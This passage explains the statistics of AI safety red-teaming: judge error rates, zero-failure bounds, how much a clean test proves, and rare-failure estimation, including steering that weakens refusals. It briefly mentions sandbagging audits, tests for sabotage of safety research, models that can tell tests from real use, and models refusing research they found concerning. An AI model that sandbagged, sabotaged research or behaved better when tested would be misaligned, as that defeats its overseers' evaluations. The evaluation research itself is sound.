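| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same outputs would yield a rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B would look excellent in a paper that reported only precision, where it scores best, but it misses more than four-fifths of the harmful outputs. Gao used a single dataset and didn't tune the prompts for the general-purpose models, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of larger judges or better prompts, but they are a good reason to check whichever judge a study uses.

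Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 53% × 0.835, or about 44%, which is close to the human figure. But this correction doesn't count the harmful outputs that the judge missed, and precision changes with the true rate. If the classifier kept the same error rates on a safer model, for which *a* is 10%, it would flag about 24% of outputs. Multiplying by 0.835 would then give 20%, twice the true rate.

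A better correction is to solve the judge equation for *a*:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. It recovers the 10% in the example. In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates from human labels, preferably on outputs from the same model under the same attack, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result.

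The judge equation is also useful for checking published error margins. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over long conversations, two doctoral students labelled a sample of conversations to test the automated judge. In the 279 usable ones, the judge had a false positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of violations. From these rates, the paper estimates an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. Under the equation, the average error would be that small only if the true success rate were between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 90%, the judge would report about 78%.

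Judge errors distort attack success rates most when one successful attempt is enough to count a request as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a model that never produced a harmful answer could have an attack success rate of 98% with 392 attempts per request. Testing the judge on single responses would not reveal the problem, because a 1% error rate looks very good.

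Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this in practice. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The sample excluded the obvious refusals that the first judge had screened out, so the four judges would probably be more accurate on all responses. But an any-success rate depends on the flagged responses.

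One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 random variations of each request. On a small model, Gemma 3 1B, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. People can then read each request's flagged responses until they find one that is really harmful, and count the request as a success only if they do.

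## What a test with no failures shows

A test with no failures gives a *null result*. For example, a developer might put 520 harmful requests to a model, have people read the responses, and find that the model refused every request. The measured failure rate is then 0%, but the true rate may well be higher, because a model that rarely fails will often get through 520 requests without failing. If the requests are a random sample and failures are independent, the developer can calculate how much higher the true rate could plausibly be.

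### The zero-failure bound

If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, all *n* requests go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have been unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of *n* independent requests produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, fewer than one such test in 20 would have no failures. For 520 requests the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and for 520 requests it gives 0.58%.

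James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells its main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is a poor reason to switch. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in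 their series of keyhole operations.

"95% confidence" means that a tester who uses the method on many models will set the bound too low for at most 5% of them. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that this model's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The same formula can run in the other direction, from a failure rate to the chance of a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this chance the false-certification probability. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass a 520-request test clean 59% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes 2,995 requests, whereas for a model that fails once in 100 it takes only 299. (The 59% is the chance that such a model passes. It is not the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe.)

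All this assumes the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. In an AI test, thoroughness depends largely on the judge. If the judge flags nothing, the tester can divide the bound by the judge's true positive rate. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of harmful outputs in Gao's comparison, so using it raises the bound for 520 requests only to 0.59%. Using Qwen2.5-3B, which caught 5.9%, raises it to almost 10%.

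### How far a clean result should move opinion

From a bound alone, a regulator can't work out how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, uses a likelihood ratio for this. It compares how probable the result would be from two hypothetical models, a riskier one that fails at rate *p_u* and a safer one that fails at rate *p_s*. For a clean test of *n* independent prompts,

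likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The regulator multiplies their prior odds that the model is the riskier one by this ratio. Kaur sets the safer rate at half the riskier one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who was 50% confident that the model was the riskier one should lower their confidence only to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the same person should lower their confidence to about 7%.

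Solving the formula for *n* gives the test size needed for each level of reassurance. Kaur sets these out as a "claims ladder", which the table below follows. The columns give the riskier model's failure rate.

| What a clean test achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the riskier model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The riskier model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
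| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. A run with no failures on one of those seven is good evidence that a model fails less than once in 100 prompts, but even the largest suite is much too small to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

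The row a regulator needs depends on how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and on the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur multiplies these two numbers. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad, and who starts from even odds, needs a test that divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 100.

Kaur then fixes a limit on how many independent prompts a tester can afford and proves two theorems about it. For any required change in the odds, there is a boundary failure rate of roughly

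p_min = ln(required factor) / [limit × (1 − r)]

where *r* is the safer rate divided by the riskier one. Above the boundary, some affordable test can deliver the change if it comes out clean. Below it, no affordable test can, however varied its prompts. With a limit of 100,000 prompts and a requirement to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and get their assurance from other kinds of evidence.

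The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur says, elementary, but the boundary depends on the assumptions. Running a million prompts lowers it by a factor of ten. Comparing the riskier model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, halves the number of prompts required. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, halving the odds then takes about 69,000 prompts, which is within Kaur's limit. "No feasible benchmark" therefore means none within a chosen budget for a chosen pair of hypotheses, and a developer should state both the budget and the hypotheses.

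Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than showing that one model rarely fails. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. A tester using AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time.

### When one failure favours the safer model

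It seems obvious that one observed failure should count for more than a clean test. Kaur shows that this depends on how many failures the riskier model would have produced. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in *n* prompts is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The first factor comes from the failure and is 2 when the riskier model fails twice as often. The second factor comes from the *n* − 1 successes, is below 1, and shrinks as the test gets longer. The table, calculated from Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, gives the change in the odds.

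| Riskier model's failure rate (safer model: half) | Chance that the riskier model passes clean | Effect of a clean test | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier model |
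| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier model |

If the riskier model fails on 1% of prompts and the safer one fails half as often, 520 prompts should produce about five failures from the riskier model and two or three from the safer one. A single failure would be fewer than expected from either model, but much less surprising from the safer one. If the riskier model's rate is instead 0.01%, either model would probably finish the test with no failures, so that result is almost no evidence of which model was tested. A failure would be about twice as likely to have come from the riskier model.

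If the riskier model fails on about 1.3 in 1,000 prompts, a clean test divides the odds by 1.4 and a single failure multiplies them by 1.4, so the two results carry equal weight. The riskier model then has an even chance of passing clean. The rate at which they do is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million.

Kaur claims that a clean test is stronger evidence than one failure above the crossing point, but the two results favour different models only when the riskier model's failure rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. At the 1% rate Kaur uses as an illustration, the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure (measured in bits, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). Both results favour the safer model at that rate, and no failures would be expected to favour it more than one failure does. Between the crossing point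 and 2.7 in 1,000, a clean test is stronger evidence for the safer model than one failure is for the riskier model. At 2 in 1,000, for example, the clean test favours the safer model by 1.7 to 1, while one failure favours the riskier model by 1.2 to 1.

These comparisons also concern how often a model fails, so they don't weaken an existence proof. A reproduced failure still refutes the claim that a model never fails, even in a test where it favours the lower of two rates, and "the safer model" may be far from safe. If the failure is usable instructions for a nerve agent, a regulator will not be reassured that the model probably gives them in 0.5% of cases rather than 1%. Kaur estimates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a model can produce an output at all by one over the chance of a false finding, or by 20 if that chance is 5%. A test on random prompts with no failures leaves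 those odds almost unchanged, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does will usually pass such a test.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

A red team that searches for failures and finds none has also produced a null result. Kaur's formula covers this case if we replace the two failure rates with two search success rates. Let *q1* be the chance that the search succeeds on an unsafe system and *q0* the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. An unsuccessful search then has the likelihood ratio

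(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of random prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. If the team would instead break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, even five unsuccessful searches would reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight. If it would break 90% of both, its failure to break a system would be no evidence. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the formula, and measured values for a real team are hard to find.

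An attack success rate is therefore not enough to interpret an unsuccessful search, since it doesn't separate *q1* from *q0*. AISI experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so people would notice if they found none in the next one. How reassuring that would be depends on how often they would break an acceptable system in the same time, and nobody has a collection of acceptable systems on which to measure this. Kaur accepts that *q0* is harder to estimate than *q1* and suggests using an upper bound for it, which gives a cautious value for the evidence.

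To estimate *q1*, testers need a *positive control*, a system that they know has the failure. They run the whole procedure on it and record whether the procedure finds the failure. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a test found no failures because the system is safe or because the test is weak.

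A few controls, however, provide only weak evidence. If a search catches all ten controls, the zero-failure bound applies to its misses, and the search could still miss up to 26% of such systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team of testers tried to identify which of ten models deliberately underperformed on tests. The paper says that ten models and one team were too few to estimate a detection rate. It also warns that a method that works once the testers know the answer might not have worked blind. Developers also build most controls by deliberately training in a failure, and a failure that arose by accident may be harder to find.

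A detection rate measured on a control will also be too high for the tested model if that model behaves better when it recognises a test and the control doesn't. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI tested four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, for sabotage of safety research and found none. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 could tell the sabotage tests from real usage data when asked to. This doesn't show that they recognised the tests while taking them, or that doing so changed their behaviour. Both models also frequently refused to take part in research they described as concerning, which left them little opportunity in those runs to sabotage the work covertly.

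What counts as one trial matters as much as the success rates. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts all follow from the same ideas. Kaur counts a second trial only if the whole search is repeated from the start, by a different person or with a different random seed, and with no shared information. Treating the 100 prompts as 100 trials would raise the likelihood ratio to the hundredth power and make a modest result look conclusive. Even separate teams may be less independent than they seem if they have all read the same papers on jailbreaks.

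### How many trials a test contains

A fixed list of prompts has a milder version of the same problem. Test designers often write prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 153. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is an approximation. For a bound that anyone will rely on, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

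AdvBench's prompts may be far from independent. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% were near-identical to another prompt under a strict similarity threshold. Under a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. If the 520 prompts were worth only 57 independent trials, or 11% of the total, a test with no failures would give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. The usual bound of 0.57%, which counts every prompt as independent, is too optimistic, although the effective number of trials is probably higher than 57 because each group of near-duplicates is worth at least one trial and models sometimes treat similar prompts differently.

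Repeated sampling causes clustering too. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions made the margin of error in real tests up to three times as wide. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, tripling its width is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample.

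Developers don't always report enough for readers to make the correction. Kaur gives an example from 2023, when Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that four had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with a failure. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a failure but not the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

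Kaur doesn't discuss a problem with clean tests, which is that a tester can't estimate the correlation *ρ* from them because every result is the same. The tester has to get *ρ* from another source, such as an earlier model that failed on some of the same prompts.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent. They applied this method to the safety system of a nuclear power plant and found that simply assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

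### Whether the test resembles use

A zero-failure bound applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur points out that if the inputs a system fails on are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all real use, the system could pass without a single failure and then fail nearly every time in use.

Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is expected of lists of harmful requests. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

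A model that passes a test harder than ordinary use won't necessarily do at least as well with customers, though a developer might argue that it should. Engineers argue this way about bridges, since a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the argument seldom works for software because programs fail on specific combinations of inputs, not when some measurable stress gets too high. Language models probably share this weakness. A model that refuses 520 blatant requests for help with crimes may still mishandle a worried parent's question about medicine.

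### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three ignores everything known before the test, which can make it too pessimistic. Winkler and colleagues return to the contrast agent and suppose that doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, those doctors should put the 95% limit at 0.11% instead of the 1.8% the rule gives. Starting from "no opinion" isn't neutral, because statisticians represent it in several ways that, with no failures in the data, give limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

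A high bound is not always the cautious choice, either. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false positive rate was at most 0.023%. Using that bound as the rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A realistic estimate of the false positive rate gave 5.3%, almost three times as high. Similarly, if a monitor that watches an AI agent has never raised a false alarm, anyone who assumes the highest plausible false alarm rate as a precaution will take the first real alarm less seriously than they should.

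A favourable prior belief is harder to justify for AI models. Chemists may have good reason to expect a new agent to resemble the old one, but developers have less reason to expect a newly trained model to share its predecessor's rare failures, or lack of them. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose every product so far has been reliable enough. With no other information, *n* successes out of *n* give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will be too. After ten successes that is 92%, which is far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

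### What engineers learned from ultra-reliable software

Aviation met these limits decades ago. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to check a requirement of that order. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

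Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for running time. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for some time without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for at least that long again before failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without one. If prompts stand in for hours, a test of 520 prompts with no failures gives an even chance of about 520 more uses without a failure. A service with a million uses a day reaches that number in 45 seconds.

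A common way around the problem was to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. For example, if a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and a separate classifier misses one in 1,000, the two together would let through one in a million, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cast doubt on such assumptions by citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others. A request disguised well enough to get past a model may also get past a classifier. Supporting a bound of one in a million by testing the combination directly takes about three million prompts without a failure.

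A test of three million prompts is large but feasible, unlike the tests that flight control would need. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so for short conversations the number of trials is a much smaller obstacle than it was for aircraft. It is still a serious obstacle for agents whose tasks take hours, although sampling methods that concentrate on likely failures can reduce the number of trials needed.

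In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main question, they said, was now whether to trust the test equipment and whatever decides that an output is correct. In an AI test, the judge makes that decision. Over three million prompts, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

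A clean record can support much stronger claims if the system has a real chance of containing no faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that as a program with some chance of being fault-free runs without failing, an assessor can become almost certain that it will survive any given number of further uses. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, and the assessor's guaranteed confidence then levels off below certainty, however long the program runs afterwards. It may be reasonable to hope that a small shutdown program in a power station is fault-free, but not that a large language model is, given that AISI has broken every one it tested.

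Repairing a program after a failure doesn't restore the evidence from its earlier failure-free tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a faulty repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount, so confidence in the new version requires another long run without failures. AI developers often retrain and adjust their models, and a test with no failures is strictly evidence only about the version tested.

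Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much failure-free running a given claim needs, and left readers to decide whether that much testing was feasible. If it wasn't, they saw only a few honest options: deploying the system with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirement, setting a less strict requirement and defending it openly as an acceptable risk, or not deploying the system. In 2011 they denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although readers have often cited them for one.

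## Estimating how often rare failures happen

Random testing gives a failure rate, but it may take millions of prompts to turn up a rare failure. A search finds failures sooner but doesn't show how often they happen in real use. Some methods combine the two by sampling where failures are common, then correcting for how much this exaggerates their frequency.

### One prompt, ten thousand answers

The *per-query failure probability* is the chance that one fixed prompt yields a failure when the model answers it once. Testers often draw a single answer per prompt. One random answer to each of many prompts gives a fair estimate of the average failure probability but reveals little about any particular prompt. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers will almost always look the same as one that never fails.

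In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For comparison, they took one "greedy" answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
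|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is an any-success count. The greedy column only approximates the result of asking once, because users normally get a randomly chosen answer. Repeating a greedy test can't reveal the rarer answers, which can change how models rank. When Angell and colleagues drew few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but when they drew about 1,000, it answered more requests harmfully.

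Judge errors inflate any-success counts, but Olmo's figure of 17.9% limits how common those errors can have been. If they were spread evenly over the requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, because a higher error rate would have produced a higher figure. This limit may not apply to the other models, whose answers may have been harder to judge.

### Sampling where failures are common

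Drawing 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes more than three million answers per model. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number. The tester draws answers from a *proposal*, a second model that fails more often, and gives each failure a weight to correct for the change of model:

estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × M(x) / U(x) over the k sampled answers

Here *h(x)* is 1 if the judge counts answer *x* as a failure and 0 otherwise. *M(x)* is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, and *U(x)* is the probability that the proposal would. A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate *M(x)* and *U(x)* by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

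Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal fails in 20% of its answers. In 500 answers from the proposal, the tester sees about 100 failures. If their mean weight is 1 in 2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

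If every failure in this example had the same weight, the estimate's standard error would be about 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise. Weights are never that even in practice, so the reduction in sample size is smaller.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. For harmful requests, they partly removed the direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, which makes the model less likely to refuse. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the token probabilities of the original and steered models, or let the steered model write only the opening of an answer. The resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 unsteered answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were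 enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Plain sampling could check the importance sampling estimates only for failures common enough to turn up in 10,000 answers, and the comparison left out requests that produced no failures. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling. An estimate that small is best read as "extremely rare" rather than as an exact figure.

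The method is unreliable when the original model can fail in a way that the proposal seldom does. In the example above, suppose half of the original model's failures are blunt instructions and half are instructions disguised as fiction. The proposal gives blunt instructions in 20% of its answers, each with a weight of 1 in 4,000, but gives disguised instructions only once in 10,000 answers, with a weight of one half. About 95% of tests with 500 samples will contain no disguised failure, and their estimates will be around half the true rate. In the other 5%, a single disguised failure is enough to raise the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, even though most are too low. Stronger steering makes failures more common but can make this problem worse, because it moves the proposal further from the original model.

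Finding a failure is easier than estimating how often failures happen. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The final agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts, too rarely for them to learn its weaknesses directly, so they trained a predictor of falls on data from earlier versions that fell more often. Testing the starting positions that looked most dangerous produced a fall with about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing. Estimating the rate of falls to within a factor of three took 34 times fewer attempts than random testing. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 198-fold and 14-fold, respectively. The reduction is smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate. Both the search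 and the estimate depended on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one.

### From a red-team search to a rate

Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt and studied random variation in the answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead made the model deterministic and drew the prompts at random. They showed that testers can use any red-teaming method to estimate a failure rate through importance sampling, if they can calculate the weights. This requires knowing how likely the search was to try each prompt and how likely that prompt is in the population of interest.

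The public contest with 1.8 million attacks lacked these weights, because nobody can calculate how likely a contestant or a customer would be to write a particular prompt.

Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by using artificial prompts, such as strings of random English words, whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then estimated how often small models would choose a given token next. They established the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. When each estimate was limited to 65,536 model runs, importance sampling did best.

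Wu and Hilton also tested *activation extrapolation*, in which the tester fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the failure. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding a failure. To argue for pursuing it, they use the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256 for that string. A language model might likewise have failures that nobody can find by searching but whose probability a tester could estimate from the model's internal workings.

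### Two methods from 2026

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe proposal. The program starts many answers from the original model and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals, it pauses and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, then divides each group's total weight equally among its answers. For example, if a group with a total weight of 0.001 now contains 50 answers, each gets a weight of 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

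Poor sorting makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Ideal sorting would require knowing each unfinished answer's chance of failing. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this chance, before the model has written anything, is the probability the tester wants to estimate. Liu and colleagues instead sort by imperfect indicators, using the model's internal activations early on and the judge's score later.

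They compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on a tiny model trained to write children's stories. For one opening line, about a million plain samples put the rate of toxic stories at 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, one of the better versions of the weighted ensemble averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, and importance sampling averaged 1.67. The standard deviations across runs were larger than these averages, at 2.0 and 3.7 in 100,000 respectively. Plain sampling of the same size would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9. On this prompt, the weighted ensemble therefore needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, while importance sampling did no better than plain sampling. The estimate from a million plain samples rests on only about 13 toxic stories, too few to tell which average was closer to the truth.

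On Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble came closer than importance sampling to the reference rate for all three kinds of harmful request that Liu and colleagues highlight. But this was hardly a test of rare failures, because the failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers. Plain sampling of the same number of answers, 1,024, would have found about 3 to 39 of them.

A clearer advantage is that the tester can reuse the samples if the definition of failure widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, estimates from reused samples stayed within about 3% of the reference rate for the best versions of the weighted ensemble. Importance sampling's error grew from 3% to 58%, because its proposal was built to produce the original kind of failure and seldom produced the milder stories that now counted. Developers often revise their rules on what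 a model may say, so reusing samples could save a lot of retesting.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, sample a model's internal activations instead of text. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into about 30 successive steps that each have an even chance, and a program can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. At every step, the program discards the activations furthest from failure and makes varied copies of the rest.

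Searches through text often find no examples of the rarest failures, which gives an estimate of zero. This method largely avoids that problem, but it may count activations that no real text would produce. It also relies on an assumed shape for the distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on Wu and Hilton's artificial prompts and models of one to four layers, so its performance on a modern chatbot is unknown.

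Their results also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. When underestimates and overestimates mattered about equally, their method did best or nearly tied for best. When underestimates mattered much more, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation did best because its estimates tend to be too high. That bias could help someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept, but it would waste the time of someone deciding which of 1,000 minor failures to investigate.

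### Forecasting the worst prompt

Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how it will respond to prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the per-query failure probability *f* of each prompt in a small set, then extrapolates to the worst prompt in a much larger set using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

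They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log f), which rises as *f* rises. Let *S(ψ)* be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume a straight-line relation:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where *a* is negative

Among *n* prompts, the worst should score at roughly the level that a share 1/*n* of all prompts exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

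ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Under this relation, −log f shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in about 160,000 answers and the worst of 1,000 fails once in about 8,000. Then −log f falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, reduce it by a quarter each time, to about 5.1, so the worst of those prompts should fail once in about 160 answers.

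The theory allows other tail shapes, and many but not all of their measurements followed a straight line. They tested the forecasts on older Claude models, using machine-written prompts requesting information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

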